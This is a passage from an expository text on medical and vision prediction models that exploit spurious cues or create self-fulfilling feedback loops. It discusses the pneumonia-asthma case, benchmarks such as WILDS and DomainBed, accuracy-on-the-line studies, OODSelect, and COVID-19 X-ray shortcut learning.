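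Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before anyone trains a model. Random predictions can't depend on the applicant, so if outcomes differ between the groups by more than chance, the predictions must be influencing them. Let *s* be the sum of the outcome rates in the two groups and *d* the difference between them. In the simplest case, where the outcome depends only on the prediction, the minimum number of people per group for a test at the usual 5% level is

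*N* = 3.841 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

If 20% of applicants default after one prediction and 30% after the other, *N* is about 144. If the rates are 20% and 21%, *N* is about 12,500, so a test of any practical size could miss weak feedback. Few hospitals would also agree to issue random predictions about who needs treatment.

### The pneumonia model that learned asthma was protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

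The rule was true of the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that asthmatics died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. Asthma therefore affected the risk of death in two ways. It raised the risk directly, but it also led to early, intensive treatment, which lowered the risk by more under the hospitals' practice.

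The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct that pattern but had no good way to find others like it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model had an AUC of 0.857 on held-out patients, the highest of the five methods they compared. It also counted asthma as lowering the risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project's researchers hadn't noticed the pattern for the last two conditions. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these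 conditions, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

A test at another hospital would confirm the asthma rule if doctors there also sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. Asthmatics there would die at a lower rate than other patients, so using the rule would make a model more accurate. Tests at twenty such hospitals would all confirm the rule, and a developer who deleted it would probably see the model's score drop slightly.

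The rule that asthma lowers risk depends on asthmatics being treated in hospital, so using the model to decide whom to admit would break it. The model would give asthmatics a low risk and the hospital would send them home, where, without intensive care, their asthma would make them more likely to die. The model's accuracy would then fall, but only because patients had died. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise care just to collect data without this bias. They could find and remove the pattern only because they could read the model.

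### A prediction that confirms itself

Asthmatics would lose treatment because the model predicted that they would do well, so their deaths would be evidence that it was wrong. But when patients lose treatment because a model predicts that they will do badly, their deaths make the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens.

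In a hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients it would help.

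Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy does nothing for the first group but raises six-month survival in the second from 20% to 40%.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

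Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC of a model with a single two-valued feature is the average of two shares. In this example, these are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. Both were 60 out of 100 under the old policy, for an AUC of 0.60. Under the new policy they are 60 out of 80 (75%) and 80 out of 120 (67%), so the AUC rises to about 0.71, even though 20 more patients die.

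Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC can't fall in this setting if the treatment never does harm and goes to the patients with the better outlook. Whether a rise is good news depends on the earlier policy. The AUC rises when the gap between the two groups widens, and only one group's treatment has changed. If the centre had previously treated nobody, a wider gap would mean that the patients with the better outlook were living longer. A falling AUC can also be good news. If doctors use a model to identify people at high risk of a heart attack and give them an effective preventive drug, fewer of them have heart attacks, and the model's predictions look less accurate.

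A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would flag the model in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to anyone's outcome. But they note that many experts recommend updating models whose performance changes. An updated model would predict 20% survival and be well calibrated, but it would still steer radiotherapy away from the patients who need it.

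The proofs cover only the case of a single binary feature and a centre that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, harmful deployments sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to contrived numbers, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. To find out whether a deployment helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

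Doctors' predictions can form the same loop. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors and family withdraw life support because his prognosis is poor, so nobody will find out if it was wrong.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to review 1,431 deaths after cardiac arrest at one centre, most of which followed the withdrawal of life support for a poor neurological outlook. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of recovery with continued treatment, but all the experts reviewing the case thought so in only 15.9%. In 69% of cases, they all put the chance below 5%. Most of the pessimistic predictions may well have been right, but a model trained on these deaths cannot learn which ones were wrong.

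In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) studied 101 comatose patients who had continued treatment for at least four weeks, which weakened the loop between prognosis and treatment decisions. Two or more unfavourable signs, such as absent reflexes or certain brain-wave patterns, gave no false alarms within 14 days. Only 33 patients had a good outcome, so a false-alarm rate of several per cent remains possible, and doctors still knew the test results. But the study is some evidence that the signs predict a poor outcome for reasons other than the decisions they prompt.

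### Is a cue that always works a fault?

One could object that a cue which predicts the label in every hospital and every year is good evidence, whatever the designers intended. Doctors have long used signs that they couldn't explain. The intended evidence is also only correlated with the label in the data, and designers may have chosen it out of habit. If a known cause keeps the cue in place, its success isn't luck. Discarding it lowers accuracy, perhaps in new places too, since Nastl and Hardt found that predictors using every available feature were more accurate than those using only causal features, even in new domains. On this view, critics who call the cue spurious have to name a situation in which it fails. Otherwise, they are only saying that the model isn't what the designers expected.

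Tests cover only a sample of the places where a model might be used. Even if a cue holds in ten hospitals picked at random, it could still fail in about a quarter of all hospitals, because ten random picks would all avoid that quarter about 5% of the time. Developers rarely pick hospitals at random, and hospitals that follow the same treatment guidelines are likely to share cues. Intended evidence could equally fail somewhere untested. The risk matters most when nobody knows why a cue works, and so nobody knows which change to watch for.

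Another reply is that the errors can fall mostly on particular groups. A classifier that uses only the ground can score 90% in every country and still get every camel on grass wrong. An asthmatic who lives far from a hospital may not get the early care that made asthma look safe. Averages can hide large groups of such cases. A classifier that uses the intended evidence also makes errors, so a defender of the cue can fairly ask whether it would do better on these cases, though it clearly would for the asthmatic sent home with pneumonia.

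The strongest reply to the objection is that acting on a prediction can change the facts that made it accurate. The asthma rule held wherever asthmatics got intensive care, but it was meant to be used to decide who gets hospital care. In the radiotherapy example, the cue works better after deployment only because patients are going untreated, so its success in further tests doesn't justify relying on it.

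*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical case in which a hospital refuses a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted survival is under 10%. If the technology improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't notice, because none of them would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that such predictions obstruct learning even when the outcome would have been the same without them.

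A model can also give the right answer for a reason that misleads the people who use it. A doctor who concludes from the pneumonia model that asthma protects the lungs has learned something false, even if every risk score is accurate. For this reason, Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their model causally. The problem matters little if nobody sees or uses the model's reasons, but many people want explanations so that they can decide what to do next.

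The objection holds when a prediction doesn't affect the outcome, the practices behind the cue stay in place, the errors are acceptable to those who bear them, and nobody draws conclusions from the model's reasons. A researcher who wants to estimate how many patients had sepsis last year can reasonably use antibiotic orders. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for actuarial use, though it needs repair before doctors use it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they receive, and the model predicts this well. But if the insurer stopped paying for asthmatics' intensive care because the model rated them low-risk, it would be making a treatment decision, and the model would no longer be safe to use.

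## What WILDS, DomainBed and comparisons of many models show

A benchmark can expose a classifier that identifies animals by the grass around them only if grass predicts the animal less reliably in the new photographs than it did in training. Researchers who study how models perform in new domains mostly use two public collections of datasets, DomainBed and WILDS. For most of their datasets, neither collection records which cues a model might use or how reliable those cues are in the test data. Researchers have had to infer this from how the data was collected and from thousands of models' scores.

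### How WILDS is built

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in several fields to assemble the ten WILDS datasets, which cover camera-trap photographs, tissue slides, images of cells, molecules, wheat fields, online comments, two kinds of satellite imagery, product reviews and computer code. In five of them, every test domain is new to the model, and the usual score is an average over the test data. The online comments dataset has a subpopulation shift, meaning that the test covers kinds of data the model saw in training but in different proportions. Its score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The other four datasets combine new domains with a score that emphasises groups or cases that are difficult for models.

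WILDS included only datasets that came from a realistic use, offered training data from several domains, and showed a large drop in accuracy under the shift. Koh and colleagues left out several datasets because models did about as well after the shift as before, including one of driving scenes in new locations and others of reviews from new years or product categories. Requiring a drop in accuracy tends to exclude shifts that leave a misleading cue as useful as before, like the second country full of cows on grass, because such shifts often cause no drop. But accuracy also drops when pictures are merely harder to read, so a dataset can qualify even if its shift doesn't weaken any cue's link to the label.

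Koh and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the new data. A model trained to find wheat heads in images of European fields scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from elsewhere, a gap of 26 points. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. The researchers therefore replaced part of the training set with half of the images from the test regions and tested on the other half. On those images, the new model scored 63.3% and the model trained only on European images scored 49.6%, a gap of 14 points. About half of the original gap may therefore have come from harder images.

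Koh and colleagues left a dataset of police stops in New York out of WILDS. Models that predicted whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and places than for others. The shift explained none of this gap, since training a model specifically on those groups or places didn't help. Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing had made the data noisier.

### What changes in four of the datasets

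The table gives the scores of models with standard training on four WILDS datasets, along with what the dataset descriptions reveal about cues.

| Dataset and task | What changes | What is known to stay the same | Does an identified cue change its link to the label? | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: find tumours in lymph-node tissue | Hospital, including staining and imaging | Half of the images show tumour in every split | None identified; staining changes, but its link to tumours is not reported | 93.2% | 70.3% |
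| iWildCam: name the animal species | Camera, background, light, angle, mix of species | Every species in the test also occurs in training | Suspected: certain backgrounds go with certain species, and new cameras have new backgrounds | 47.0 (F1) | 31.0 (F1) |
| FMoW: name the land use in satellite images | Year, from before 2013 to 2016 and later | The five world regions and 62 categories | None named in the main description | 48.6% | 32.3% |
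| CivilComments: flag toxic comments | Which comments count towards the score | Source of the comments; random division of articles | Yes: the mention of a demographic group no longer predicts the label within a scored group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

In FMoW, both scores are for the worst of the five regions. Scores are similar across regions on images from the training years, and a gap appears only on later images. iWildCam uses an F1 score, which combines the share of a species' animals that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species. The benchmark averages this score over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Plain accuracy on iWildCam fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone could have concluded that the new cameras barely affected the model.

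Camelyon17 has the largest gap of the three datasets with new domains or years, and perhaps the least to do with a misleading cue. Its small images come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, and developers use the fourth to choose settings and the fifth for testing. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its slides looked the most different. They also balanced the classes within each hospital, so a model gains nothing by recognising which hospital an image comes from. A slide's staining could still be a cue, because some slides contain more tumour than others, but the drop can be explained without such a cue. When Koh and colleagues moved just one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a rise that unfamiliar colours would explain quite well.

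CivilComments is the only one of the four in which the test targets a known cue. Toxicity classifiers can learn to treat a mention of Black or Muslim people, for example, as a sign of abuse, so the benchmark scores toxic and harmless comments separately for each of eight groups mentioned. This cue probably does not explain the whole gap of 36 points, because it should mainly cause a model to flag harmless comments, and the standard model was less accurate on toxic ones. For instance, it correctly classified only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mentioned religions other than Christianity and Islam. Toxic comments are a minority in the training data. When the training procedure drew toxic and harmless comments equally often, accuracy on the worst group rose to 69.2%, even though the procedure did not take into account which groups the comments mentioned.

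Even a model trained to balance its errors on toxic and harmless comments correctly passed 92.6% of the harmless comments that mentioned Christians, but only 72.2% of those that mentioned Black people. It also caught 79.6% of the toxic comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 69.2% of those that mentioned Christians. This pattern is consistent with the model treating a mention of Black people as evidence of toxicity, though people may also have labelled some of these comments less consistently.

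### DomainBed and the success of standard training

By 2020, researchers had published many training methods meant to help models generalise to new domains, each tested in its own way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, to compare these methods under the same procedure. They ran nine methods on seven datasets, including Colored MNIST and PACS. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among the models it produces, and they tried three ways of choosing. Carefully implemented standard training did as well as the best specialised methods. According to the 2021 conference version of the paper, standard training had a higher average even when compared with the best published competitor for each dataset.

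The WILDS results were similar. Koh and colleagues tested three specialised methods, which scored between 59.5% and 68.4% on Camelyon17, below the 70.3% of standard training. The exception was CivilComments, where a method that focuses on the worst-performing group reached 70.0%, only slightly above the 69.2% from balancing the labels.

These results may show that the methods don't work, which is how they are often read, but the same results would appear if the methods worked and the tests didn't reward them. A method that taught the classifier to ignore the ground would have lowered its score by five points in the country where the ground matched the label in 85% of photographs. A benchmark made up of such countries would rank standard training first. DomainBed includes Colored MNIST, which reverses a cue, but that dataset is only one of seven in the overall average.

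Later work has changed how researchers read DomainBed and WILDS. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It also notes that NICO++, a later benchmark of 200,000 images, introduced measures showing that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. The paper's own benchmark, for models that combine several kinds of input such as video and sound, adds tests with corrupted and missing inputs. These tests are useful, but corrupting an input doesn't change what a cue predicts.

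Another difficulty is that developers now usually start from a model already trained on a large general collection of photographs such as ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) found that this earlier training may be the main source of a model's accuracy in the test domain, especially if that domain resembles ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that newer models learn from so much of the web that their training data may include the test domains. A high score on sketches is then weak evidence that a model can generalise from photographs to sketches, because it may have been trained on many sketches.

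### Accuracy on the line

Another way to study a shift is to compare many models at once. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training source (ID) and on shifted data (OOD), then plotted one point per model, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical.

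Both axes use the probit scale, the rescaling Φ<sup>−1</sup> defined earlier. It maps 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 97.7% to 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 84%. On this scale the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a re-creation of that dataset, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (an *R*² of 0.997). For FMoW it accounted for 98.4%. Larger training sets, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

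The line usually lay below the diagonal, so models lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues concluded that raising ID accuracy reliably raises OOD accuracy too, but left open whether this is the best way to raise OOD accuracy. Others went further, arguing that if models often relied on spurious cues that fail in new data, some of the models with the highest ID accuracy should do badly after the shift. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned many models and reported no case in which more accurate models had overfitted to spurious features. That result made it easy to conclude that such cues rarely matter in practice.

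A small theoretical model that Miller and colleagues offer to explain the line also suggests where this argument goes wrong. Each input is a list of *d* numbers. The inputs of one class scatter around an average *μ* and those of the other class around −*μ*, with spread *σ*. The shift multiplies *μ* by *α* and the spread by *γ*, then adds to *μ* a step of length *β* in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained before the shift, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

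|Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>OOD</sub>) − (*α*/*γ*) Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>ID</sub>)| ≤ (*β*/(*γσ*)) √(2 ln(2/*δ*) / *d*)

The right-hand side is small when *d* is large, because a random direction among thousands of dimensions is almost unrelated to whatever the classifier uses. All models then lie close to a line of slope *α*/*γ*. With *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1, as in the paper's simulation, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets about 82% after the shift, and one with 99% gets about 95%.

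In this model, multiplying *μ* by *α* weakens every feature in the same proportion, the shape of the cow as much as the grass. No model gains or loses an advantage by preferring one feature to another, so the ranking stays the same. Reversing the colours in Colored MNIST instead flips one feature that models use and leaves the rest unchanged. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. A neat line is therefore a sign that the shift didn't single out the features on which the models differ. It doesn't show whether the models use those features for good or bad reasons.

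Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On iWildCam, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch. When they added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, the line accounted for 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. On Camelyon17 they found no precise line, and models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.

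### Inverse patterns and the choice of models

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, suspected that earlier studies had missed trade-offs because of the models they compared. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17, which differed only in their random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten passes through the data, and repeated this with ten random seeds. This produced 1,000 classifiers with standard training.

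They also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes models apart. It trains 24 copies of the last layer together and adds a penalty whenever two copies are sensitive to the same features:

*L* = *L*<sub>classification</sub> + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> ∇*g*<sub>*i*</sub> · ∇*g*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here ∇*g*<sub>*i*</sub> describes how copy *i*'s answer responds to small changes in each feature. The product is large when two copies respond alike, so training pushes them to use different features as well as to classify correctly.

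Within a single network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose. The trend was faint among the standard classifiers, which all had similar ID accuracies, and obvious among the varied ones, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then declined. Teney and colleagues then plotted their standard classifiers again, pooling all ten networks and keeping only the classifiers trained for ten passes. The decline disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found, with similar ID accuracies and widely scattered OOD accuracies.

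They found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets, this time without the method that pushes models apart. One was Waterbirds, where a bird's background is a known cue. In Camelyon17, nobody knows which features the declining models came to rely on. Whatever those features are, researchers who stop training or choose among models at the point of highest ID accuracy may miss the models that would do best on shifted data.

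The evidence is mixed on whether to choose models by their ID accuracy or by their accuracy in another domain. Koh and colleagues report that choosing by ID accuracy gave better OOD results in DomainBed, but choosing by accuracy in another domain was as good or better in WILDS. They suggest this may be because most WILDS datasets have many more domains, which makes the domain used for choosing more like the one used for testing.

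An inverse pattern doesn't prove that a model relies on a spurious cue either, though it is a reason to look for one. Mislabelled training data can also turn the correlation negative, as the later experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* showed. The paper also proves a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier, in terms of the label noise and of nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. Roughly, a model that fits wrong labels has to use something in the input that sets those examples apart, and this can be an irrelevant detail. Doing so adds little error on familiar data, but it can add a lot when the irrelevant details change. Spurious cues can make this worse by drawing the model away from the more complex features it was meant to learn.

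### The 2025 audit

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues applied their conditions for a well-specified test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most of the datasets showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also had higher accuracy on the shifted one. This suggests that testing on these datasets cannot distinguish models that use spurious cues from models that don't. It would also explain why standard training so often ranks first on these benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's account, the same analysis of CivilComments found spurious correlations to be a concern in text as well as images.

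The audit lists the few datasets that qualify and draws some principles from them, including to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change circumstances abruptly. In an ordinary year, two hospitals may X-ray the same sorts of patients for the same reasons, so any cue that depends on those habits will hold in both. In 2020 those habits changed everywhere, and Koh and colleagues mention that COVID-19 altered the mix of chest X-rays. A test that compares two years at one hospital could therefore break links between cues and diagnoses that would still hold in a test at a second hospital.

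Salaudeen and colleagues also advise against averaging results over datasets, since the average can hide the result from one benchmark that exposes a cue when several others don't. This seems right. Their other main recommendation, to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, is harder to apply, because whether a benchmark shows this pattern depends on the models as well as the data.

Results on Camelyon17 can support or contradict accuracy on the line, depending on the models and the hospital. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend for its test hospital, and Teney and colleagues found a negative one within single networks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues tested 944 models on two other hospitals from the dataset, hospitals 4 and 5. The correlation was 0.99 for hospital 4 and 0.80 for hospital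 5. Rank correlations, which are less affected by a few very bad or very good models, were 0.81 and 0.48.

### Searching for the examples on which better models do worse

The subsets with negative correlations in *Aggregation Hides* come from a method called OODSelect, which needs no list of cues and no labels for groups. It works as follows:

1. Train a large number of models on the same data, and measure each one's ID accuracy.
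2. Record which of the shifted examples each model gets right.
3. Choose a subset size *S*, and give every shifted example *j* a weight *s*<sub>*j*</sub> between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step so that accuracy on the weighted examples correlates as negatively as possible with ID accuracy.
5. Check the correlation on models that played no part in choosing the weights.

In symbols, the method minimises

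corr(acc<sub>ID</sub>, acc<sub>OOD</sub>(*s*)) + *λ* (*S* − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)²

where the last term penalises weights that don't add up to *S*. Nothing guarantees that a subset with a negative correlation exists.

The number of models ranged from 710 for CivilComments to 4,200 for VLCS, a DomainBed dataset that combines four collections of photographs. The models covered more than 35 designs and varied in their settings and earlier training. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to find each subset, 20% to choose among versions of it, and 20% to measure the final correlation.

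The check on new models is essential because someone could reverse the ranking of almost any two models by choosing which photographs to keep. Suppose that of 100 photographs, a better classifier gets 80 right and a worse one gets 75. Both are right on 65, only the better one on 15, and only the worse one on 10. If someone deletes the 15 photographs that only the better one got right, it scores 65 out of 85 (76%) and the worse one scores 75 out of 85 (88%). This reversal results only from the choice of photographs to delete. But if hundreds of other models show the same reversal on the remaining photographs, something about those photographs must be responsible.

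For the chest X-rays, the models had to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on four public datasets and tested on 71,433 images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The main text gives the correlation as −0.60 for a subset of 55,000 images, but the detailed results give −0.46. In smaller subsets the correlation was much stronger, reaching −0.99 for 30,000 images.

For each dataset, the next table lists the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as clearly negative (their cut-off is −0.3), with the correlations from their detailed results.

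| Shifted data | Correlation, all examples | Largest negative subset | Correlation in subset | Correlation in subset, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
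| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps, one location | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The size of the subset and the strength of the evidence both vary widely. For chest X-rays and CivilComments, both measures agree in direction at nearly every subset size. For PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17, the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of unusual models may be producing the negative figure. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions hold by rank, which is true for the X-rays but overstated for PACS and hospital 5. The PACS result is weak anyway because its standard error is 0.17.

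Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference abstract that a positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging over unlike examples. In another version of the paper, they write "is often". The table supports the weaker wording.

### What the chosen examples have in common

The random subsets show that size alone doesn't produce the reversal. The control for difficulty, which used the most frequently misclassified examples, is weaker than it looks. For up to 1,000 X-rays its correlation is exactly zero, probably because nearly every model gets all of these images wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. With 7,500 X-rays the correlation is −0.44, compared with −0.98 in OODSelect's subset of that size, so the method clearly finds more than difficulty there. The evidence is much less clear for Camelyon17's hospital 5, where the rank correlation is −0.74 among the 2,500 most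 frequently misclassified images and 0.26 in OODSelect's subset of the same size.

Salaudeen and colleagues also checked whether models of similar design were simply making similar mistakes. They chose subsets using some families of networks and measured the correlation on other families. The correlation weakened but stayed negative for the X-rays. Different designs may well pick up different cues, or the same cues to different degrees.

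Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the shifted images furthest from the training images, as measured by a network that places similar images close together. The correlation on these images was often positive, for example 0.52 for ten images from PACS. Ten images that OODSelect chose from VLCS gave −0.92. As in the experiments with blue digits, looking for the most unusual data was a poor way to find data on which a cue fails.

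We mostly don't know what the chosen examples have in common. The X-rays come with medical information, so Salaudeen and colleagues could compare the subset with the full set. The share of images labelled as normal was nearly the same (39% against 38%), but 68% of the subset had a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining of the lungs, against 61% of all the images. The shares of men and women, of racial groups and of patients with support devices also differed. Support devices include tubes and drains, so some models may have used a chest drain as a cue. Salaudeen and colleagues didn't test this. A test would need the same X-rays with and without the drain.

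For ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the chosen images apart. The answers for camera-trap images were sensible and included frost, motion blur and glare. But the suggestions for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, included X-ray images, and those for the PACS sketches included extreme weather. Salaudeen and colleagues found the method inconsistent. They add that people may be unable to perceive many of the features models use, in which case no description would help.

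Without a known cue, the inverse pattern could have other explanations. The X-ray datasets, for instance, follow different annotation guidelines. Suppose the training labels count a slight irregularity as abnormal and the new hospital's labels count it as normal. The better a model has learned the training rule, the more often it will disagree with the new labels on borderline images, so it would show the inverse pattern even if it used only lung tissue. Wrong test labels could have a similar effect, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. The failures could still be harmful, but a developer would need to fix the labels if they caused the pattern and the model if it relied on the wrong evidence.

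Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, gave a different result. They can sort images into categories without any training on the dataset in question, and when Salaudeen and colleagues tested them this way, the negative correlations disappeared. The lowest correlations between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the chosen examples were 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for the camera traps, 0.94 for the chest X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues advise against concluding from this that newer models no longer have the problem. These models never trained specifically on the original data, so they had no particular reason to learn its cues, and both sets of images were equally new to them. Alternatively, since the datasets are public, both sets may have been in their training data. In either case, the comparison does not test whether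 the models rely on cues from the data they did learn from.

A more basic objection is that a correlation that holds across an entire new dataset isn't spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply with the example of gender and occupation. If a bias is common throughout society, naturally gathered data will contain it in both the training and test sets. A recommendation system that relies on it will keep a high average score while giving poor recommendations to people who don't fit the pattern. A tester who already knows the cue can look for those people directly. OODSelect is more useful when nobody knows the cue, but it requires training hundreds or thousands of models, and someone still has to work out why the better ones fail.

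## External validation in medicine

OODSelect requires training hundreds of models to look for a hidden cue, which few medical teams could do. They usually have one model and rely on external validation, testing it on patients from another hospital. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* (2026), a review of models that predict tumour genetics from scans, calls external validation at several independent centres the "non-negotiable minimum standard".

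Testing a model at a second hospital is useful because the scanners, staff and patients are different, so a model that has learned the quirks of the first hospital should do worse there. Using new patients also prevents some kinds of leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training. For example, a brain scan is a stack of neighbouring slices, and *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) warns that slices from one patient can end up in both the training and the test data. Many models are never tested on external data. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, only 16.7% of studies on diseases of the brain's blood vessels used independent data for validation.

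Some researchers expect external validation to expose any model that relies on the wrong evidence. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) lists several shortcuts that models have used on chest X-rays, including the font of a hospital's text labels, chest drains, and signs that staff X-rayed the patient lying down. It claims that shortcuts "inevitably collapse under real-world distributional shifts". This is probably true of the fonts, but other hospitals also use chest drains and X-ray their sickest patients lying down.

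### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so many teams took them from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who investigated these models as a graduate student, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such "worst-case confounding" lets a model learn to recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

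DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way as the published models. They used two datasets, each combining two public collections.

| Dataset | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408 from 262 patients, taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites | 112,120 from 30,805 patients at one US hospital (ChestX-ray14) |
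| II | 1,596 from 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 from 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia (PadChest) |

These sizes are for the full collections, but DeGrave and colleagues used only frontal views and left out patients who were lying down. Dataset I was assembled in the same way as the data for the published models. Dataset II was meant to be fairer because both of its collections came from the same region and research team, but they still covered different periods and different numbers of hospitals.

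The networks did well on held-out X-rays from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Presumably this means half of the AUC above 0.5, the score of a random guess. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on Dataset II and badly on Dataset I, so taking all of Dataset II's patients from one region had not solved the problem.

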